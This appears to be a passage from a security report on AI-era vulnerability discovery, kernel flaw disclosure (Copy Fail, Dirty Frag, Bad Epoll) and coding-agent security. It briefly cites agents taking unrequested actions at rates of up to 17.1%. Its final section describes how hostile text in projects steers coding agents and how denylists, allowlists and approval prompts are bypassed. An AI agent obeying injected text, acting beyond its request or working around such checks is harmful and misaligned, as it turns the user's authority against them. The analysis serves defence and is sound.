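Chrome's figures also jumped. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. The average rose from fewer than 47 per version to 536. The total does not separate sandbox escapes from minor bugs, and it reflects how fast flaws are being found and fixed more than how many are left.

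According to Mozilla's documentation, the core of Firefox's Windows sandbox is Chromium's, so a flaw there could affect both Firefox and Chrome.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate the number of flaws in code, under strict assumptions. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

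Suppose that two reviewers read the same program separately. Reviewer A finds 10 flaws and reviewer B finds 8, with 4 in common. B found 4 of A's 10, or 40%. If B finds 40% of all flaws, then B's 8 must be 40% of the total:

*N* ≈ 10 × 8 / 4 = 20

Together the reviewers found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different flaws, so about 6 of the estimated 20 remain unseen. The estimate is unstable with such small numbers. If the reviewers had found 3 flaws in common, the estimated total would have been about 27, and with 5 in common it would have been 16.

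A bigger problem is the assumption that A's finds are a fair sample for measuring B. Suppose that the program really has 100 flaws. Twenty are shallow, and A finds each of these with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4. Neither reviewer can find the other 80. Then on average

- A finds 20 × 0.5 = 10 flaws
- B finds 20 × 0.4 = 8 flaws
- both find 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4 of the same flaws

These numbers are the same as in the first example and again give a total of 20, but 86 flaws remain, not 6. Nothing in the reviewers' results shows the difference, and more reviewers of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

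In general, let *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* be the chances that A and B find flaw *i*. For large numbers of flaws, the estimate comes out near

*N* / (1 + cov(*a*, *b*) / (*āb̄*))

where *N* is the true total, *ā* and *b̄* are the average chances, and the covariance is positive if flaws that are easy for A also tend to be easy for B. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low. Here it is 0.032 and the product of the averages is 0.008, so the estimate is a fifth of the true total.

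Two agents running the same language model with similar prompts are likely to find many of the same flaws, so the formula could underestimate the total. If they found 10 and 8 flaws with 7 in common, the formula would give a total of about 11.4. They would already have found 11 different flaws, so almost none would seem to remain, even if both agents had missed many others.

Reviewers with different strengths cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Google says fuzzing is still especially good at finding bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of Chrome. If a fuzzer and a language model are each good at finding what the other misses, they will find few of the same bugs, which raises the estimate. If they find none of the same bugs, the formula gives no finite answer.

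Bug bounty records are hard to use for estimating how many flaws are left. Google's general reward programme, which is separate from Chrome's, now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. Easy flaws may be running out, or many more people may be searching, often with the same few models. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know who searched which code and for how long, as well as the number of duplicates.

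Capture-recapture is still useful as a warning. If two competent reviewers find almost entirely different flaws, many more probably remain. A large overlap is reassuring only with independent evidence that the reviewers work differently.

### One attacker and 5,000 testers

A defender who finds far more flaws than an attacker may still miss the one the attacker finds. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (not the author of the 1972 Air Force study), illustrates this with a lone attacker and a defender who has thousands of testers.

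With round numbers, the argument goes like this. Suppose that a large system has a million flaws, and that finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. The attacker works 1,000 hours a year and can expect to find

1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 flaw

The defender employs 5,000 full-time testers, who work a combined 10 million hours a year. They find about 10,000 flaws, or 1% of the total, so the chance that they have found the attacker's flaw is also about 1%.

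A sandbox reduces the attacker's chance of success more than the testers do. In the example, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw in a year. Suppose half the flaws are in the renderer, half are sandbox escapes, and an attack needs one of each. If the attacker divides the year equally between them, the chance of finding at least one renderer flaw is 1 − e<sup>−0.25</sup>, or 22%. The chance of finding an escape is the same, so the chance of finding both is about 5%.

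Some real flaws are easier to find than others. The defender's testers and the attacker will both tend to find the easy ones, which makes the defender's chances better than 1%. The correlation that makes capture-recapture unreliable helps here, because a defender who searches the same way as attackers will find more of the flaws they would have used. It doesn't help much against an attacker with an unusual method.

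Removing whole classes of flaws helps against both kinds of attacker. Google's engineers are extending MiraclePtr, a technique that makes it much harder to exploit memory a program has already released, to more of Chrome's C++ code. They are also rewriting some of the most error-prone components in Rust. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) reports that Google offers a $250,128 bonus for exploiting memory that MiraclePtr protects.

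### When openness helps both sides equally

Publishing Chrome's source code makes flaws easier to find, both for Google's outside testers and for attackers. In *Open and Closed Systems Are Equivalent* (2005), Anderson argued that under ideal conditions these two effects cancel out.

His argument uses a rule from the study of software reliability. In a large system whose flaws range from very easy to very hard, testers find and fix the easy ones first, and after *t* hours of testing the rate at which new flaws appear is roughly

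*K* / *t*

for some constant *K*. Now suppose that keeping the source secret makes everyone's search *k* times slower. The testers' *t* hours are then worth only *t*/*k*, so more flaws remain, and an hour of effective searching would find them at the rate *kK*/*t*. But each hour of the attacker's time is worth only 1/*k* of an effective hour. The attacker finds flaws at the rate

(1/*k*) × *kK*/*t* = *K*/*t*

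which is the same as for the open system.

The result depends on the *K*/*t* rule. Suppose instead that all flaws are equally hard to find and that secrecy makes searching ten times slower. If testers of the open system have worked long enough to find each flaw once on average, about 37% of its flaws remain, compared with 90% in the closed system. But attackers can also search the open system ten times faster, so they find flaws there about four times as fast. After five times as much testing, less than 1% of the flaws remain in the open system and 61% in the closed one, and attackers find flaws in the open system at about a ninth of the rate in the closed one. In this model, publishing code improves security only if enough people test it.

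Secrecy also has to slow attackers and testers equally, and often it doesn't. A company's own testers can read its secret code, so if they do most of the testing, secrecy mainly slows attackers. Theft of the code can reverse this advantage. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 spying campaign against technology companies, which they attribute to groups linked to China. The campaign targeted intellectual property, potentially including source code. The thieves could search any source code they stole for flaws, while honest outsiders still couldn't read it.

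Finally, once testers find a flaw, it has to stop being useful to attackers. In Chrome, a fix becomes visible in the public code before most users receive it. Google says fixes typically take weeks to reach the main version, although the most serious ones arrive sooner. In the meantime, an attacker can study the change and exploit the flaw. Google is trying out two security releases a week to shorten this period, but an update takes effect only when the user restarts the browser.

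## Linux kernel flaws in 2026: disclosure when the fix is public

Chrome's users get their updates from Google, but most Linux users get the kernel from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which adapts the developers' public source code and releases its own packages. As with Chrome, a fix therefore becomes public before most people can install it. The delay is especially dangerous for containers because they share a kernel, so a program that takes over the kernel from inside one container controls the others too.

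### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let any ordinary user of a Linux machine become administrator by changing a few bytes in the kernel's working copy of a file that the user had permission only to read. Im (2026) reports in *Copy Fail*, the advisory from the security company Theori, that one short script worked unchanged on all four distributions the company tried. The attack did not depend on lucky timing. It also left the file on disk unchanged, so tools that look for altered files on disk would miss it.

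The flaw came from three changes to the kernel, in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Im says that each was reasonable in isolation. The first let an encryption routine use some of its caller's memory as scratch space, which was harmless while only the kernel called it. The other two gradually gave the routine access to files from ordinary programs. A reviewer who checked the 2017 change by itself could easily have approved it, because the danger came from an unwritten assumption that another developer had made six years earlier.

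A researcher and an AI tool found Copy Fail together, though people often credit only the AI. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, already suspected that this part of the kernel mishandled data from files. He described this in a prompt to Xint Code, Theori's AI tool, which searched the kernel's encryption code in about an hour and ranked Copy Fail as its most serious finding.

The kernel keeps one working copy of each file for the whole machine, so a change made from inside one container can reach the others. In Ubuntu's announcement, *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, Stanescu (2026) warned that the flaw might let a hostile program escape its container, though nobody had yet published an exploit that did so. Xint's *Copy Fail*, the finders' website, rates container clusters, servers that build and test strangers' code,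 and sandboxes for AI agents as high priority.

Some sandboxes offered more protection. In a virtual machine, an attacker who used Copy Fail would control only the guest's kernel and still have to break out to the host. A system call filter could also block the interface the attack needed. Xint recommends such a filter for untrusted programs even on patched machines, since few such programs use the interface.

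### Twenty-eight days with a public fix

The dates come from Im's advisory, Stanescu's announcement and a later security notice, Ubuntu's *USN-8310-1* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| March 23 | Theori reports the flaw to the kernel security team | 0 |
| March 25 | Developers propose and review patches | 2 |
| April 1 | The fix enters the main public kernel | 9 |
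| April 22 | The flaw receives its CVE | 30 |
| April 29 | Theori publishes the details and a working exploit; Ubuntu sends out a temporary workaround | 37 |
| From April 30 | Ubuntu announces the flaw and later adds repaired kernels | 38 or more |
| May 26 | A Ubuntu notice includes the fix for kernels used in Microsoft's Azure cloud | 64 |

The kernel developers acted quickly, but the distributors seem to have learned how serious the flaw was on the same day as everyone else. Xint, which found the flaw, disagrees, saying on its website that it held the exploit for a month while distributors prepared patches, and that the major patches were out when it released the exploit. TechSpot reports that the exploit came out before major vendors had patches ready. Ubuntu's account supports TechSpot's report, because on April 29 Ubuntu had only a workaround that disabled the affected module. One hosting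 company took its systems offline for several hours while it installed the fix.

Nobody in the kernel project had a duty to warn the distributors. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a member of the kernel security team, explains that the team gets a flaw fixed and merged into the main kernel but makes no announcements to anyone. He could not remember whether Theori had described how serious the flaw was, because "hundreds, if not thousands" of reports had arrived since.

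When a critic called this process opaque and seemingly hostile, Kroah-Hartman replied, "Hostile to whom? Distros that do not follow the stable kernel releases?" He has a point, because a distributor that ships each new stable release gets the fixes without judging which are urgent. But many distributors keep an older kernel for years and copy selected fixes into it. They had to recognise this fix among thousands of changes, and for the first three weeks it had no CVE.

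### An exploit from a public patch

A second case followed within days. Hyunwoo Kim found two related flaws, known together as Dirty Frag, and reported them to the kernel developers on April 29 and 30. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), he also sent patches to the public mailing list for network code. On May 7 he gave the details and an exploit to linux-distros, a private list where distributors prepare for disclosures. They had planned to publish on May 12.

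The embargo failed the same day, when someone outside it published an exploit for one of the flaws. A researcher who calls himself SiCk wrote that he had built his exploit from the public fix. SiCk (2026) says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he had no contact with anyone on the private list and did not know the planned date. Another researcher had already remarked in public that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail. Kim then published everything with the distributors' agreement, although one of his two flaws still had no patch.

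The dates are consistent with SiCk's account. If it is right, the embargo would have failed even if everyone on the private list had kept the secret. The embargo covered Kim's explanation of why the change mattered, but a skilled enough reader could work that out from the change itself.

Language models are making this kind of reading easier. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours of receiving public patches. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each release came out.

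### Three positions on disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing the details immediately. The best argument for it is that attackers may already know about the flaw, and owners can't defend themselves against a flaw they don't know about. On March 23, an owner who knew about Copy Fail could have switched off one little-used module without waiting for a patch. The drawback is that many attackers who would never have found the flaw also learn about it.

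Coordinated disclosure avoids that problem if the explanation and the repaired packages come out together. Jeremy Stanley wrote on the public oss-security mailing list that the distributions he knows copy fixes into their own versions of the source so that their packages are ready when the advisory appears. This works well if few outsiders find the flaw during the embargo and the people who know about it use the time to prepare.

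A third position is to repair a flaw without mentioning security, in the hope that attackers overlook one change among thousands. Owners who install every new version are still protected. The kernel project's practice comes fairly close to this, although most of its fixes eventually get a CVE. An intelligence agency goes further when it keeps a flaw for its own use and tells nobody, not even the developers. The agency can argue that reporting the flaw would protect few people if no one else was likely to find it.

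For the kernel, coordinated disclosure with a short embargo looks like the best of the three, as long as distributors hear about serious flaws as soon as a fix is ready. Staying silent about a flaw is much less attractive now that a model can read every change as it appears.

### How long a secret may last

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that the developers prefer to release a fix as soon as it is ready. A reporter or an affected company can ask for a delay of up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow for testing and a large coordinated release.

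The linux-distros list also has a 14-day limit, but it starts with the first message to the list, whether or not a fix exists. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* adds that embargoes under 7 days are preferable. Reporters still tend to use most of the time allowed. Three entries from early 2026 in Openwall's statistics show embargoes of 11.7, 13.7 and 14.2 days. To keep the two limits from conflicting, both bodies tell reporters to contact the kernel developers first and the distributors only after there is a fix.

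Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once the fix is in a public repository, but it makes an exception for some kernel flaws if the fix doesn't look security-related. Dirty Frag shows that this exception is fragile, because it depends on guessing what outsiders will notice.

If Theori had written to linux-distros on April 1, when the fix became public, the limit would have required the details to be published by April 15, two weeks earlier than they were. The distributors would have had two weeks' warning instead of none.

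Organisations that report flaws to many different companies allow more time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, gives them 90 days. If a patch arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the patch. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw, much like Wasmtime's advance notices. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has long published flaws after 45 days by default, whether or not a patch exists.

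The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, gives vendors 120 days to fix them. Lbath and colleagues found that, across 1,417 of its advisories, the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. Vendors seem to use most of the time they get. Chrome is an exception, and in 2026 it fixed flaws from outside reports that credited an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days.

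From September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The duty applies to companies that sell products containing Linux, but not to volunteers who contribute code to the kernel. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so they don't end an embargo, but more people learn of the flaw.

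### How often two people find the same flaw

An embargo is safest when nobody else is likely to find the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) also gives RAND figures of under 1% within 90 days and about 40% over 14 years.

In 2017 Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris made a much higher estimate, 15 to 20% a year, but they studied different flaws from RAND's. They counted duplicates in the public records of browsers and other popular software, where many people were searching the same code. RAND had a private collection of flaws with working exploits, whose owners had probably chosen them partly because they were hard to find.

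Both estimates are older than the AI tools of 2026, and nobody seems to have measured a comparable rate since. The recent evidence consists of individual cases and the impressions of maintainers:

- One of Kim's two flaws reached the kernel developers again nine hours later, from another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen.
- In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language behind many websites, within six weeks. Lbath and colleagues say that attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended.
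- The kernel documentation says that flaws found with AI regularly come from several researchers at once, "often on the same day".

We can't use such cases to estimate how often people independently find the same flaw, because people remember these collisions and have no reason to notice flaws that only one person found. The cases do show that it is no longer surprising for two people to find the same flaw within days of each other.

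Two benchmarks have tested only whether a language model can find a known flaw again when given the right file. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos, with three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts and found three of the six flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once and Kimi K2 never did. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $61, or roughly $12 for each success. *HoF-Bench* (2026) found that models could rediscover most of a set of real flaws that AI had found, but no single run found most of them. Repeated runs helped, and spreading the runs over several models helped more.

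These results provide little evidence about an attacker who has to search the whole kernel without knowing where to start. They are more worrying once a fix is public, because an attacker can then see which file and lines changed.

### An embargo under three rates of rediscovery

A simple model shows how rediscovery affects the best length for an embargo. Suppose that a fix is ready and distributors begin to prepare packages in secret. If the finder publishes immediately, no machine has a repaired package. After 7 days 20% of machines still lack one, after 14 days 5%, and after 90 days 1%. Let *u*(*T*) be this share after *T* days, and let *q*(*T*) be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently within that time. If that happens, count every machine as exposed. The expected share of exposed machines is then

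*E*(*T*) = *q*(*T*) + (1 − *q*(*T*)) × *u*(*T*)

The table gives this share for three rates of rediscovery by attackers. The first is RAND's annual figure, spread evenly over the year, and the other two are invented.

| Length of embargo | 5.7% chance in a year | 50% chance in 90 days | 50% chance in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 days | 20% | 24% | **60%** |
| 14 days | 5% | **15%** | 76% |
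| 90 days | **2%** | 51% | almost 100% |

In the middle column, for example, an attacker has about a 10% chance of finding the flaw within 14 days, so the expected share is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or about 15%. The best of the four choices, in bold, falls from 90 days to 14 and then to 7 as rediscovery becomes more likely.

The model is too pessimistic about long embargoes. An attacker who finds a secret flaw may use it on only a few valuable targets, since wide use would reveal it. Some people who rediscover a flaw are not attackers, and most researchers who report duplicates are honest. However, a repaired package protects a machine only once its owner installs it. Faster work by distributors would favour a shorter embargo at any rate of rediscovery.

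With Copy Fail, most distributors were not preparing anything, so *u*(*T*) stayed near 100% for all 37 days. Waiting could only increase the risk, and the public fix increased it further after April 1. Such an embargo is hard to justify whatever the rate of rediscovery.

So far, the public record of attacks shows little sign of a change. Lbath and colleagues examined flaws that entered the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws within 90 days of their CVE records. The median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Attackers may not be using the new tools much, or the catalogue may miss attacks that use them.

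### More reports than maintainers can handle

The organisations that issue CVEs published 89,749 records in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Lbath and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder. Most records list no tool, so the true share of flaws found by AI is unknown and probably much higher.

In May, the kernel's developers changed their rules for reporting security bugs. Willy Tarreau, who wrote the changes, explained in *security-bugs* (2026) that because of automated reports, the security team was getting far more messages than it needed to see. Experienced reporters now write directly to the maintainers of the affected code, and usually copy in the security team only if there are very few recipients. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'* records that the documentation's maintainer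 rushed out the new text hoping that "some of the bug reporters might actually read and pay attention to it".

Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes a message in which Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI is public. Under the kernel's documentation, anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance should now treat it as public, but should offer the maintainers a working demonstration privately instead of posting it.

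The rule makes sense for a flaw that anyone can find by running a popular model on the same file. Keeping such a flaw secret would achieve little, and discussing it openly brings in more people who can help fix it. The rule fits Copy Fail less well. Lee's prompt contained an idea that few other people had, so someone else was less likely to find the flaw, but the new rule would have required him to treat it as public on March 23. A better test would be how easily someone else could repeat the search. That is harder to enforce than asking whether the reporter used AI, but a reporter who wants secrecy can get around the AI question by not mentioning it.

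Like Google, the kernel's developers now want short reports with proof. They also ask for plain text and, if possible, a tested fix, and they warn that they may ignore reports that don't meet these requirements. Reports seem to be improving in some projects. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found most reports invalid in 2025, but in 2026 he described a large volume of good ones. According to Ubuntu's security blog, in October he gave a week's notice of a release with fixes for 22 flaws.

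Good reports still take time to deal with. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes by the share of their reports that led to a fix:

| Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI finder, selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Anthropic, which had made its strongest model available only to selected partners, tracks what happens after a report and publishes running totals and a record of individual findings. The gap between its two rows suggests that outside review helps but doesn't prove it, because the reviewing firm may have received the more serious findings, or the direct reports may be newer. For similar reasons, Lbath and colleagues warn against comparing the programmes too closely. They also point out that only 26%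 of reports from syzbot, an automatic kernel fuzzer older than any of the language models, were fixed within 90 days.

If a finder sends a thousand valid reports and the maintainers can fix only 250 before a fixed deadline, the finder must either publish 750 unfixed flaws or extend the embargo while other people search the same code. Sending a tested patch with each report helps, though someone still has to review it. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one programme that did this.

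### Bad Epoll: what a clean AI review can miss

In April 2023, one change to the kernel introduced two serious flaws into epoll, a part of about 2,500 lines that lets programs wait for events such as incoming data. Anthropic's model Mythos found one of them, and the company's record of the finding, *ANT-2026-CM0TCREP*, shows that both the model and the kernel's maintainer rated it high. Jaeyoung Chung, a doctoral student at Seoul National University, announced the other, CVE-2026-46242, in *Bad Epoll*. He submitted it to a Google programme that pays at least $71,337 for a working kernel exploit.

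Both flaws are race conditions, in which the result depends on the order in which two parts of the kernel act. In Bad Epoll, one part could release a piece of memory while another was still writing to it. *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android* (Schaumann, 2026) reproduces Chung's full account. An ordinary program could use the flaw to gain administrator rights, and code inside Chrome's renderer sandbox could reach it too. A system-call filter could block the interface behind Copy Fail, but nearly every program needs epoll, so owners could not disable epoll and had to wait for a patch.

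Chung offers two reasons why Mythos may have missed the flaw he found. The dangerous moment lasts only about six machine instructions, so the order of events is hard to imagine even when reading the code. The kernel's main detector of memory errors also usually doesn't catch the flaw once the neighbouring flaw is fixed, so a model that tried to reproduce it might have found nothing wrong. A search that discards whatever it can't reproduce, as the one on Wasmtime did, would tend to miss flaws like this.

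He infers from Mythos's discovery of the neighbouring flaw that it examined the code closely. That is plausible, but Anthropic's record describes what the model found, not what else it read. Bad Epoll is therefore good evidence that a flaw can remain next to one that a strong model has found, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

The value of a clean review depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose that a piece of code has a 20% chance of containing one serious flaw, and that the model would find it half the time. After a clean review, the chance that the flaw is there falls to

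(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

If the model finds that kind of flaw only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%. A second review by the same model may add very little.

The flaw was also hard to repair. Chung reported it on February 17, and the maintainers proposed a patch the same day, but the patch was wrong and the discussion stalled. He reported the remaining problem on April 22, and a correct fix entered the main kernel on April 24, 66 days after his first report. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes also failed to remove the flaw completely.

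GCVE's *CVE-2026-46242* (2026) dates the public CVE record to May 30. A distributor that relied on such records to decide which fixes to apply would have learned of Bad Epoll 36 days after attackers could read the fix.

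## Coding agents: sandboxes and approval prompts under attack

A coding agent reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands to build and test it. Three of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. An attacker had to get a program running on the victim's machine before using Copy Fail or Bad Epoll. A coding agent routinely runs programs on its user's machine, and a sentence in a file it reads may be enough to influence which programs it runs.

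### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer at the office downloads the source code of the bookkeeping program and asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the project and proposes a command, which runs once the programmer approves it or a rule allows it. The agent then reads the output and starts again. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's in-house team of attackers, lists many of the ways hostile text can reach the agent.

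| Step | Who can supply text | Whose authority the step uses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project | The programmer, and anyone who contributed code, documentation, a bug report or an outside package | The programmer's right to read files |
| Propose a command | Everyone whose text the model has read so far | None yet |
| Approve by rule | The agent's maker, the employer, and whoever wrote the settings files in the project | That of whoever set the rule |
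| Approve by hand | The agent's software, which may display names that an attacker chose | The programmer's |
| Run the command | Whoever wrote the scripts and settings that the command loads | The programmer's, minus whatever the sandbox takes away |

Strangers can influence every step, but the command runs with the programmer's authority. Prompt injection can therefore make the agent a confused deputy, which misuses that authority on behalf of attackers who gain no rights of their own.

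### What changes in the threat model

Any text an agent reads can act as an instruction, so the office can no longer treat some files as data and others as code. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a program that loads extra code while it runs. Browsers load code this way whenever they open a page, but they know which address each script came from and can restrict it accordingly. Agents have no equally reliable way to tell where an instruction came from.

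Training can make a model less likely to obey a stranger, but it can't rule this out. If nothing else stands between the model and a harmful command, the model is part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a base. Suppose that hostile text in a popular project succeeds against an agent one time in a hundred, and that 300 programmers each give their agent a task that leads it to the text. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

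1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

A sandbox avoids this problem for the actions it forbids, because the kernel refuses them however the model behaves.

The agent's behaviour is also not fixed in advance. The bookkeeping program had one job, so the office could write two rules and leave them alone, but an agent's job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs the right to comment. Few people would write a new policy for each request, and reviewers can't read the program beforehand because the agent writes it during the task.

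Coding agents can cause trouble without an attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, one of which found that agents took harmless actions nobody had asked for at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. Rashidi found that none of the surveyed papers on access control dealt with this behaviour. A sandbox wouldn't stop an agent from rewriting a file that the user never mentioned if the file was in the project folder.

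An action that the rules permit can also serve an attacker. Coding agents routinely run tests, for example, but tests are code, and whoever wrote them decides what they do. NVIDIA's team says attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one. Software that checks each command before it runs can't control the other processes that command starts. An operating system's sandbox covers those processes too, which is why NVIDIA's team prefers it to lists of commands.

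Finally, attackers can rehearse, as Karger and Schell did. Anyone can subscribe to the same agent as the victim and adjust the hostile text until it usually works. An attacker can also discover controls that the maker has not published. Chuyang Chen and Zhiqiang Lin of Ohio State University worked out by experiment which commands were on a list in Claude Code's private source code.

### How the three products decide

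*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual permission system for commands as three lists. A denylist blocks commands, and an allowlist lets commands run without approval prompts. Every other command is on the ask-list and goes to the user or, in some products, to a second language model that acts as a judge. A command on both the denylist and the allowlist is blocked.

Claude Code follows this pattern and also asks at startup whether the user trusts the folder. In its auto mode, a language model decides whether to approve actions in place of the user. This mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, such as shells and language interpreters, and always sends them to the model for review, even if the user's allowlist permits them. Since October 2025, Claude Code has also offered an optional sandbox for shell commands.

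The sandboxes in Codex and Cursor let the agent change files inside the project folder while protecting the rest of the machine. Both also let some commands run without approval. Codex's allowlist included a command that normally only displays a project's history. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a report from Pillar Security, reports that Codex approved the command by name without checking for arguments that make it do more. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a reward for a high-severity flaw.

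Cursor makes a more modest claim for its allowlist. Docker reports on its blog that Cursor now describes the list as best-effort in its documentation and warns that bypasses are possible. A user who takes that warning seriously will treat the list as a convenience and rely on the sandbox for protection. Pillar goes further, arguing that the industry should abandon allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. Docker has an interest in that conclusion because it sells container software, but the argument is sound as long as the environment is isolated.

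### Why lists of forbidden commands fail

A denylist matches the text of a command, though its author usually wants to block what the command does. Chen and Lin found a project whose list blocked six common ways of displaying the files that hold passwords and other settings, but not ordinary commands for copying and comparing files, which can display the same contents. A list protects a file only if it covers every command that can read it.

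To see how common such gaps are, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists with 13,332 rules from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their tool, ShellSieve, works in three steps:

1. A language model suggests what a list is meant to prevent, such as deleting a certain file, and proposes other commands that would do the same thing.
2. The tool runs each proposal in a sandbox and compares the state of the files before and after, so a bypass counts only if it has the forbidden effect.
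3. If a proposal fails, the model receives the result and tries to repair it.

Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists let through something they were meant to block, a range that Rashidi attributes to which kind of bypass is counted. The problem also affected well-known projects, since more than 44.4% of lists had a bypass however much attention their projects received.

Chen and Lin confirmed two causes of incomplete lists. Authors overlook commands they rarely use, and they deliberately leave out commands that have many legitimate uses. The lists lacked 217 commands on average. Even an author who had a 99% chance of remembering each of 217 commands, independently of the others, would list them all only about 11% of the time (0.99<sup>217</sup>).

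The list that Anthropic maintains for Claude Code's auto mode also had a gap. It omitted a text-processing tool that is present on every Unix-like system and can start a shell. If a user's allowlist includes the tool, commands that use it can run without reaching the judge. Chen and Lin confirmed this bypass by experiment and reported it to Anthropic. The bypass does not defeat every protection in Claude Code.

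The study assumes an attacker who knows the whole list and controls what the agent proposes. This assumption is reasonable because many projects keep the list in the same public repository as their code. But some developers may only want to prevent accidents, and a list that blocks the six most common commands will prevent many of them. The study also covers only seven kinds of file operation and tests the lists on their own. If a sandbox behind the list makes the password file unreadable, the gaps in the list matter much less.

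### What an approval is worth

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Chen and Lin cite a 93% approval rate among users and conclude that the ask-list largely turns into an allowlist. The rate alone does not show this, because careful and careless users can have the same approval rate. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A careful user refuses it, along with 69 harmless requests that seem unnecessary, and approves the other 930. A careless user who approves 93% of requests at random also approves about 930, but has a 93% chance of approving the harmful one.

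To tell these users apart, researchers would need to measure how many harmful requests users refuse, which they could do by planting harmless imitations of an attack in real sessions. Fatigue is still likely to be a serious problem. NVIDIA's team warns of the same habit, and an attacker can often try more than once. If a user catches nine out of ten harmful requests, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, of succeeding at least once. In practice, the first suspicious request may alert the user and make later attempts harder.

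A language model judging commands does not get tired, but it can misunderstand a command or be misled by text an attacker wrote. Asking the user fewer questions seems more promising. NVIDIA's team suggests letting the agent work freely inside the project folder, except on configuration files, and blocking access to the most sensitive files outside the folder even if the user approves it. An allowlist can permit a few specific operations outside the folder, and the user decides the remaining cases one at a time.

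An approval can also go out of date, which leads to the same time-of-check-to-time-of-use errors as in the Michigan system. Suppose the programmer lets the agent run a test script without asking again, and the agent later edits the script because a hostile file told it to. The approval still applies to the script's name, but the contents are no longer what the programmer saw. NVIDIA's team therefore rejects letting a single approval cover repeated runs of an action that would otherwise break the sandbox's rules.

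A coding agent could prevent a changed script from running under an earlier approval by tying each approval to the script's exact contents and asking again after any change. But an agent that frequently edits scripts would ask so often that its user would soon stop reading the prompts.

### Acting before the user has answered

Two flaws in Claude Code allowed attacks before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. Versions before 1.0.111 could run the project's code before the user agreed (CVE-2025-59536, severity 8.8 out of 10). The other flaw let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys (CVE-2026-21852, severity 7.5). Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65. Neither attack required persuading the model, because the software around it acted too early.

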